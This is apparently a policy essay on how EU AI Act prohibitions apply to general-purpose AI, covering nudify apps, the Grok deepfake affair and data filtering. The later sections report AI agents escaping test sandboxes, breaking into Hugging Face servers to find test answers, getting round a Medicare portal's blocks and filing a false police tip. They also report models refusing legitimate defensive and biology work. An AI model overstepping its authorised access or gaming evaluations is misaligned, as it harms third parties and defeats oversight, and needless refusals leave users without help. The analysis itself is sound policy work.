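The eight original bans in Article 5 are easy to apply to a product made for one of the prohibited practices, but a general-purpose system isn't made for any particular use. Suppose an employer uploads a video of a staff meeting to a chatbot and asks which employees look unhappy. The employer breaks the law, but it is less clear whether the chatbot's provider does too, since reading faces is only one of thousands of things the chatbot can do.

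The EU has tried two standards for provider liability that fall between intended purpose and capability. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, liability depends on how likely a prohibited use is. For sexual images, since 2 December 2026, it also depends on the provider's safeguards. Basing liability on intended purpose or capability alone would not be sensible. Providers define the intended purpose themselves, in their instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the provider of a general chatbot would almost never be liable. Under a capability standard, a ban on emotion recognition would cover most general-purpose systems, because any model that can describe a face can also guess a mood.

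### Systems "reasonably likely" to break the rules

The European Commission's guidelines apply the bans to every AI system, whether its purpose is specific or general (paragraph 40). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a way that Article 5 prohibits. The Commission says on its page about AI agents that the bans on manipulation and exploitation may require providers to design safeguards into agents.

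The phrase "reasonably likely" can lead to very different results depending on how it is read. Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot each week, and one in a million of them, or 700 people, asks it for something that Article 5 bans. The chatbot would pass if the standard applies to the average user, but every popular chatbot would fail if it applies to the system as a whole. A regulator would probably look instead at how readily the system complies with such requests and what the provider has done to prevent that.

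The European Commission assigns each compliance task to whoever is best placed to do it, and expects providers to keep monitoring and updating their systems after release. In practice, according to the law firm Freshfields, providers should build in safeguards, forbid prohibited uses in their contracts, give deployers appropriate information and establish any necessary human oversight. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. In the staff meeting example, the provider can train the chatbot to refuse requests to rate employees' moods, but only the employer knows for certain that the people in the video are employees.

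OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* shows how a provider passes some of this responsibility to its customers. OpenAI mentions its own technical safeguards, lists the eight original bans and tells customers not to use its services for any of them. The notice also addresses individual users, so a contract can bind private people who don't have a deployer's duties under the Act.

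In other respects OpenAI's summary is narrower than the law. It describes illegal manipulation as techniques "intended to" distort behaviour, but the ban also covers techniques that have that effect without being intended to. OpenAI tells customers to comply if they are located or established in the EU, but the Act also applies to deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. A customer who relied only on the summary could break the law without realising it.

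This division of duties rests largely on the Commission's non-binding interpretation. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that the original Article 5 does not mention providers or deployers, which leaves some doubt about whom it binds. Lawmakers specified this more precisely in the two new bans.

### The Grok affair

In late December 2025, the social network X added image editing to its chatbot, Grok. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that a flood of sexualised images began on 31 December, after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

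By one estimate, Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about three million sexualised images of all kinds between 29 December and 8 January, extrapolated from a sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

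The Commission responded by opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether X sent it a risk report before launching them. Platforms of X's size already had these duties, so Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

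Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to solve the problem. He told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the answer was to ban the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms. Parliament had called for action against undressing apps in November 2025, before the Grok affair. It added a ban to its position on the Digital Omnibus in March 2026 and reached a provisional deal with the Council by early May.

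The case for a new law is stronger for specialised websites than for X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites that undress people in uploaded photos. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular had nine million. The duties that the Commission is investigating at X apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they did not cover most of these sites.

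### What the new bans cover

The bans are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless that person has explicitly and freely consented to the creation of that particular material. Consent to a photograph or to an earlier nude image is not enough.

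Many of the Grok images would fall outside this ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban does not cover partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts hidden, so a fake bikini picture is usually outside it, however humiliating. The ban also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. It covers a realistic nude of a real person even in an absurd setting, such as on the moon.

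Article 5(1b) also excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity in the material, such as brightening an existing nude photo or changing its background. Virtual fitting rooms remain legal if they do not expose intimate parts, or do so only with explicit consent. Doctors may use AI to produce anatomical images of their patients.

Article 5(1)(bb) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of consent and even if the material is entirely synthetic. It has an exception where national law recognises a right to handle such material, for example in a police investigation. Lawmakers also had red-teaming in mind when they wrote the exception. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave so that the provider can fix it. Providers still have to check whether each country's law allows such tests.

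### The test in Article 5(1a)

Releasing a system is illegal if its intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. Even if the provider had another purpose in mind, the release is illegal when all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable result.
2. The result is reproducible, so one freak image is not enough.
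3. Users can get the result without significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

Lawmakers explain these conditions in recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. They write that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to make such material. A company may therefore train a model that can draw realistic naked bodies, and may sell products based on it if those products have adequate safeguards.

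The recital lists measures providers could use, such as removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to complaints. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. Because the state of the art improves, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028 without any change in the law. A provider cannot defend an ineffective filter by showing that its competitors' filters are no better, because safeguards also have to work.

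It is unclear how well the safeguards have to work. Article 5(1a) requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce", and neither gives an acceptable failure rate. Suppose an image generator receives 10 million requests a day, and one in a thousand is an attempt to undress a real person. Filters that stop 99% of these attempts let through 36,500 images a year, while filters that stop 99.99% let through 365. But if the stricter filters also block one in a thousand lawful requests by mistake, they block almost 10,000 lawful requests a day.

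Deployers face a simpler rule, since they break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that designs posters with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a nude, but an agency that bypasses a well-protected generator's safeguards to make a nude image of an actress does. William Fry notes that national criminal law still mostly covers private individuals.

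### An app made to undress people

An app that advertises the removal of clothes from photos falls under the ban because of its intended purpose. Its provider could avoid the ban only by limiting the app to photos of people who consent, and recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tested ten leading undressing sites. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box for the uploader to tick, which does not show that the person in the photo consented.

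The researchers used a realistic photo of a person who does not exist. None of the sites refused it, eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and five delivered a nude image for free. These images probably did not break the ban, because they showed no identifiable person. But the sites could not have known that, so the test is good evidence that they do not check for consent.

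A provider might try to hide the app's purpose. Euronews (2026) reports that sellers often market such tools as "AI art" or entertainment. But Article 5(1a) does not depend only on the purpose the provider declares, so an "art" app that readily undresses people and has no safeguards is still illegal.

### A general image generator with filters

For a general image generator, the result usually depends on the safeguards. If the generator can edit photos of people and draw naked bodies, its provider can foresee that some users will try to make naked images of real people. William Fry advises providers to keep a written assessment of this risk, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a procedure for handling reported misuse. Contract terms that forbid such images are unlikely to be enough by themselves, so a notice like OpenAI's can support a provider's defence but cannot replace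 technical safeguards.

Grok, as it worked in early January 2026, would probably have failed the test for any images showing intimate parts. Users needed only a photo and a simple request, many of them got similar results, and X took about a week to restrict the feature. The same generator could pass later if better filters made such images very hard to obtain.

Users will also look for ways around the filters, such as describing an undressed colleague as a medical illustration. The provider has to guard in advance against tricks that are foreseeable and need no significant technical change, and respond to new ones once it learns of them. A provider that runs the generator on its own computers can do both, because it can see misuse and update the filters for everyone at once.

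### A model that anyone can download and alter

The test is hardest to apply when a developer publishes an image model for anyone to download. Users can change the model and run it at home, where the developer can't see what they do with it. Article 5 applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only the model's file might argue that it has not released a system at all. Whoever adds an interface and offers the result as an app would then be the provider. But lawmakers mention open-source releases in recital 12, which suggests they did not mean to exempt them altogether.

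If the ban does apply, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the law does not define. Deleting a line of code that switches on a filter is presumably not significant, so a filter that users can remove this easily offers the developer little protection. Retraining the model on thousands of nude photos presumably is significant. Installing a small add-on file that someone else has trained is harder to classify, because it takes only minutes but changes the model's behaviour substantially. A regulator would call it significant if judging by the change to the model, but not if judging by the user's effort.

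The developer also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. This is fair to a small research group, but it could leave a company with fewer duties after release because it chose to give up control. A regulator could compensate by requiring more before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data, which users cannot undo by deleting a filter.

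Someone who alters a model to undress people in images and sells it becomes a provider with an illegal purpose. Someone who shares it anonymously would be hard to find and may not be placing it on the market, since the definition includes acting commercially. Digital Magazin's *Deepfake-Verbot ab 2026* points out that a model running on a private computer may have no provider within legal reach. Websites that host models are easier to reach. According to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*, Australia's online safety regulator warned the hosting platform Hugging Face about models that people used to make sexual images of children, and Hugging Face reportedly changed its terms of service.

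### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December, the first day of the bans, the Commission used the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep their services free of undressing apps. TV3's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains that such a request does not mean a company has broken the law, but the answers can lead to an investigation and a fine.

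The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Until the Commission finishes the guidelines, companies have to rely mainly on the recitals to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

Agora found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable that day. The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, roughly a sixth of their worldwide total. Few of the leading sites had therefore withdrawn voluntarily, although they had known the date for months. It was too early to tell whether enforcement had failed, because no authority could have completed a case within a day.

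The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in very large platforms, so it supervises Grok on X. National authorities normally supervise independent undressing sites that use someone else's model, but some countries lack a permanent authority. UA.News reports that, more than a year after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a national authority and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

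Experience elsewhere suggests that pressure on individual sites can work. The company behind three of the world's most widely used undressing services withdrew them from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month, after an official warning from the country's regulator. Another site blocked British visitors soon after the UK's regulator began to investigate its age checks. But both companies could still serve other countries, and AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* finds that apps sometimes reappear shortly after platforms remove them.

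Authorities may get further by approaching the companies these sites depend on. All ten sites in Agora's test used the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment services such as Visa or PayPal. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that 62 of 85 sites relied on Amazon or Cloudflare. Serving an undressing app does not make these companies its providers, so the new bans may not apply to them directly. But they have offices, assets and reputations in Europe, which an anonymous site operator may lack.

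### Using the same test for other harms

The safeguards test combines a ban on a use with a rule about capability. The provider may create a dangerous capability but must control it before releasing a product, whatever the product is for. This avoids the main weakness of relying on intended purpose, and lawmakers could in principle take the same approach to other harms.

Sexual images are unusually well suited to a use prohibition. A filter can often recognise both a naked body and a photo of a real person, and a regulator can check compliance by trying the product. Few people have a legitimate reason to make the prohibited images, so little useful is lost by blocking them. Other harms are harder to recognise, or harder to block without losing something useful.

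| Harm | Can the provider recognise it? | What strict safeguards could also block |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating someone's voice without consent | Partly, by requiring proof that the speaker agreed | Some satire and historical work |
| Reading employees' emotions | Rarely, because employees look like anyone else on camera | Lawful uses with customers or patients |
| Manipulating users | Seldom from one message, because the effect can build up over weeks | Persuasion that helps people, such as advice on quitting smoking |
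| Breaking into computer networks | Often not, because defenders look for the same flaws | Security testing |
| Building biological weapons | Sometimes, but early questions resemble ordinary biology | Some research on vaccines and diseases |

Voice imitation is the most promising candidate. The new ban already covers sexual audio, and a provider could ask speakers to read out a random sentence before it copies their voices. Emotion recognition at work is a poor candidate. The employer knows the facts that make it illegal and the provider usually does not, so a duty on the deployer does more good than another filter.

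Lawmakers also defended the new bans as a justified limit on free expression because the bans are "closely tailored" to realistic, identifiable depictions without consent. A ban on systems that foreseeably produce "manipulative" text would be much harder to defend on those grounds. Providers facing large fines might block much lawful speech to be safe.

The Commission could achieve part of this without new legislation by treating good safeguards as evidence that a system is not "reasonably likely" to break the original eight bans. A company could object that lawmakers wrote the detailed test for only two practices and therefore did not intend it for the rest. No court has decided the point.

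The severity of a single failure matters too. An image generator's filters might fail 100 times a day. Each failure can do serious and lasting harm to a victim, but halving the failures roughly halves the harm, and the provider can use each report to improve the filters. If a system provides instructions for a biological weapon, one failure could cause a catastrophe, and a duty to correct reported misuse would come too late. A safeguards test for such harms would have to set a far lower limit on the failure rate, and regulators would have to verify that the system meets it before release.

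## Testing whether use prohibitions contain a general-purpose system

A use prohibition can only deter someone who chooses the forbidden use, and an authority can only punish a use that it recognises. General-purpose AI can cause harm without meeting either condition. This happens in six main ways. A ban may work against some and fail against others, so a policymaker has to test each ban separately.

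### Permitted tasks that combine into a forbidden one

Suppose a city wants to rate its residents and cut the benefits of those with low ratings. An official asks a chatbot to summarise library records, merge them with a list of parking fines, and then sort the names by "reliability". A colleague asks it to draft letters about changes to benefits. Together these tasks amount to illegal social scoring, but a provider that reviewed each request separately would find ordinary office work.

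The provider's problem is partly statistical. Suppose one user in 100,000 has a forbidden aim, and each step of the plan is three times as common among such users as among everyone else. The chance that a user who has taken one step has the forbidden aim is only about 3 in 100,000. After 11 steps, if each is independent evidence, the chance is about 64%. A provider that judges requests one at a time will never have grounds to intervene, while one that reviews an account's whole history might. Such reviews intrude on the privacy of users who have no forbidden aim. They also miss projects that use several companies' products, because no provider has the full record.

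Cyberattacks provide some evidence that the danger lies in the combination of steps. Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI adds more risk across the whole course of an attack than in writing the code that exploits a flaw. With AI's help, attackers work faster and against more targets. Banning help with only the most dangerous step would leave them much of that advantage.

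Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that a list of forbidden outputs can never cover every wording and context. Lee proposes setting limits on a model's priorities instead, such as how often it ranks security above all other values, and measured these priorities in seven models using about 397,000 forced choices. Lee acknowledges that the link between such choices and a model's actual behaviour still needs testing, so regulators can't yet replace lists with these limits.

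The best reply is that the law can apply to the result. The city breaks the ban when it penalises people based on their ratings, however many harmless steps came before. This approach works well against public bodies and companies, which keep records and have staff who may complain, but it does little against an anonymous criminal.

### Agents that choose their own steps

When a person gives an agent a goal, the agent works out the steps. In 2026 several agents with lawful assignments took steps that would probably have been crimes if a person had chosen them.

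The most serious known case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws so that it could decide which safeguards they needed. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of the hosting platform Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test, and they obtained some private data.

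Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The intrusion could not have improved most agents' scores, because they already had the correct answer. They wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". When another hesitated, a third posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed".

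In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent had a much more ordinary assignment: looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test in June, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and viewed unpublished totals and file names. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which found a way around. The portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox for reporting security problems. A ban on AI hacking tools would not obviously have applied, because OpenAI was using the agent to look up health statistics.

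Anthropic disclosed a series of milder cases on 9 October. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which a model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. In another case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, so the behaviour is not confined to tests.

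The smallest of these incidents best shows the weakness of a list of forbidden acts. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Search Engine Journal adds that Claude seemed to be writing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the effects of all these cases minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

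The problem extends beyond two companies. Schwab and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report of nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. Anthropic assessed earlier, more serious incidents and identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

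Developers can reduce such behaviour by training. Anthropic deliberately weakened a test environment and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of them solvable only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This large drop took only months, but Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that they were being tested, so they may behave worse in real use.

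A lawyer might argue that whoever runs an agent should be responsible for what it does, so no new ban is necessary. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge quoted by Jose and Thomas, says policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to enter the portal. Australia's task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is still adequate. Civil liability would not depend on intent if the law made a company pay for any damage its agents cause. Such a rule would target outcomes, and it would deter a company only if the company could pay for the damage.

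### Harm before there is a product

The AI Act, including Article 5, does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market. Most of the 2026 incidents happened at that stage, when a market regulator would have had no product to inspect. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release.

OpenAI's own supervision also failed. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity by late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

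Developers need to test models for dangerous abilities before release. They often reduce safeguards to do so, because they learn little about a model's skill if it refuses every task. A policy that relies on these tests therefore creates some of the danger it is meant to control. Capability thresholds have this problem as much as use prohibitions do.

Laws against intrusion also apply in laboratories, and since October the US government has required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Notification helps victims limit the damage only after an incident has happened. To prevent incidents, a government would have to regulate how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing, which bans on uses don't do. This gap hardly matters for most of the practices in Article 5, because a system such as one for social scoring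 can't reduce anyone's benefits if it never leaves the laboratory.

### The same skill in defence and attack

While responding to the breach, Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the intruder's data. The leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need powerful tools within hours or minutes, and that applying for vetted access takes too long.

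A use prohibition handles this better than a filter. A law against unauthorised intrusion does not restrict defenders, who have permission to examine their own systems. A provider usually cannot verify that permission from the text of a request, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop people like Wolf. Providers can solve part of the problem by vetting the customer instead of the request. To meet Wolf's objection, they could approve hospitals, banks and hosting companies before any of them is under attack.

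Refusals also prevent less harm if attackers have alternatives. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, told Geo News that his company's agents had achieved similar results without the latest models. But new models still improve results. On a test with 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

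### Fable and Mythos: one model under two access regimes

Anthropic responds to this conflict by restricting two domains. Fable 5.2, the version of its model that anyone can use, blocks high-risk security work and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Organisations that need the model's full abilities can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2.

This limit applies to subjects rather than purposes. Fable can block a virologist designing a vaccine, and the company considers the virologist's purpose only if their institution applies for Mythos. The arrangement therefore combines a broad restriction with individual exceptions.

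The number of blocks has fallen quickly. At the June launch, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 started from the August level, Fable 5.2's biology blocks would be about 9% of the June level.

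Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If the August change also left the safeguards as robust as before, most of the biology requests that Fable blocked in June were harmless, and researchers lost useful help for two months. Otherwise, the public lost some protection. A regulator couldn't tell which happened from the number of blocked requests alone, and would need to know what share of dangerous requests get through and what share of harmless requests are blocked.

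The arrangement's advantage as a form of containment is speed. Anthropic revised it within weeks, while the EU took almost four years to bring its first bans into effect. But Anthropic can also loosen it on its own, perhaps under pressure from a competitor with fewer restrictions. Safeguards can be circumvented, and access rules apply only to customers, so they do not control what a model does inside the company that made it. The earlier incident that most worried Anthropic involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths during an evaluation to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

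Where a dangerous skill has one main legitimate use, a provider can take a middle route by selling that use as a narrow product and keeping general access to the skill closed. For example, business customers who have not joined the vetting programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. Unlike the model inside it, the product has a clear intended purpose.

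### Models beyond any provider's reach

All of this depends on the provider running the model on its own computers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release such a provider can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. A safety test of the original model also gives little evidence about the versions other people make from it.

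Toh and Jain acknowledge that open models have benefits. People can adapt them to neglected languages, run them privately, reproduce research and depend less on a few large companies. GLM-5.2, for example, allowed Hugging Face to keep the attacker's data and any stolen credentials on its own systems. Toh and Jain would therefore keep simple models open for learning, require registration for stronger research models, and allow only vetted, recorded access to frontier models. An independent body would assign models to these tiers. Nobody has tried this, and it would fail if one country with a capable developer stayed out. Geo News describes the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as close to the leading American models but without their restrictions on tasks such as cybersecurity.

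Use prohibitions work better for published models than their critics suggest, because users remain liable after the provider loses control of the model. An employer that uses a downloaded model to read workers' emotions breaks Article 5 just as it would with a hosted one. After publication, rules about use may be the only ones that still have an effect. They work when the user is a company that regulators can locate, but much less well when the user is anonymous or abroad.

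### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer that wants to publish a model can try to keep it from learning about a dangerous subject. Before training, software finds and removes text on that subject from the data. This leaves little for a user to uncover, whereas a model that only refuses to discuss the subject still has the knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier models. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much later retraining as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But they could still use the missing information if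 someone supplied it in a prompt. This is a serious limitation for agents, which can search the internet for that information.

Later work has tried to make removal more precise. Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn something from a single document they miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues steered what a small model learned about biology into a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. This worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabeled. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The effect grew with model size, and the largest model performed on medicine as if it had received about one seven-thousandth of the training computation.

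These results are encouraging for biology, where much of the danger comes from specialised facts that most users never need. Filtering does little for cybersecurity, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find its flaws. It does even less against agents that ignore restrictions, because persistence is not a topic that a developer can remove from the training data. Filtering also withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. It therefore suits models that a developer intends to publish, while the Fable and Mythos arrangement suits models that stay on the developer's computers.

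### Lawful uses that add up

Some harms are not any one user's fault. Suppose a country's ten payment companies each rely on an AI system that fails one day in a thousand. If they use different models that fail independently, some company will have an outage about every hundred days, but all ten will almost never fail together. If they all use the same model, they may all fail at once, about every three years, and nobody in the country can pay through any of them that day. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, and none has done anything that a law on uses would forbid.

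Job losses and the gradual weakening of people's judgement can build up in the same way. The evidence for such harms is thin, partly because few institutions look for them. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Some financial regulations already require firms to combine incidents to find common causes.

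Prohibiting more uses would not help, and neither would limiting capability, because even a modest model can become a single point of failure if everyone depends on it. Competition policy, backup requirements and support for displaced workers address these harms more directly. The failure of use prohibitions to prevent these harms is therefore a poor argument for replacing them with capability thresholds.

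### What existing prohibitions cover

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, which did not include the United States or China. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

Ordinary criminal law still covers AI-assisted hacking in these places, but the study leaves out most laws that do not mention AI. It also excludes military and national security rules. Criminal law mainly punishes people after an attack, however, and the prohibitions written for general-purpose AI add almost no protection against the most severe harms.

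Both kinds of ban are weak on enforcement. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the rest either rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or name no monitor, and only about eight of the 127 name someone else to do it. The problem is worst among the absolute prohibitions, the strictest bans, since 27 of the 39 give no means of detection.

Use prohibitions nevertheless have more legal force. About half are binding, compared with a fifth of capability prohibitions. About half also name a means of detection, compared with two fifths of capability prohibitions. The capability prohibitions come mainly from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, often in non-binding ethics principles or guidance. No prohibition in the study defines the level of capability at which it takes effect.

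These figures support use prohibitions as the more practical choice for now, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible. Schwab and colleagues find that bans are most common where lawmakers could add them to existing criminal or online safety law, so lawmakers may have written binding rules about uses because they had experience with such rules. Countries that host no frontier developer also have less opportunity to regulate what a model can do.

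### The case for regulating uses only

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for concentrating on uses in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. New methods may arrive quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories take years to reorganise around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Because AI affects society through deployment, regulators have time to respond in each sector.

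Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information needed to tell whether an act is harmful. The same persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email filters and fixes for software flaws. A bank can stop a fraudulent payment whether a person or any AI model wrote the message.

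They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power, reduce competition and leave society dependent on a barrier that could fail suddenly if someone copies or publishes a model. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when one of them fails.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind an American government that treats AI development as a matter of sovereignty. He concludes that countries without a frontier developer should govern how people deploy AI at home. Canada, for example, can inspect how its hospitals use AI without needing authority over training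 runs in California.

Use rules also avoid relying on tests that a model may detect, and they let regulators leave lawful uses alone. For example, a ban on developing weapons would still allow the thousands of harmless biology questions that a domain limit can block. Sector regulators also know their subject, so a workplace inspector can judge a hiring tool without estimating what its underlying model might do in a laboratory.

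The argument is convincing for most harms on the Article 5 list, which depend on an organisation adopting AI and applying it to people over months or years. It is less convincing for harms that can occur before adoption. The Hugging Face agents went from a test environment into another company's servers within days, and no customer had used the model that carried out most of this activity.

A defender of use rules could fairly attribute the incident to ordinary carelessness. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, staff let the evaluation continue after an alarm, and some of the credentials that the agents used were already exposed on the internet. Hugging Face also disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had identified the source, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the remedy for careless testing is a duty on developers before release, which goes beyond regulating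 uses.

Resilience also works best when a society can survive the first failure and learn from it. Banks learn from each fraud, and software companies from each intrusion. The first engineered pandemic might kill millions before vaccines and other defences were ready. A policymaker can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for nearly every use of AI and still want another kind of limit for a few extreme dangers.

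### Four harms compared

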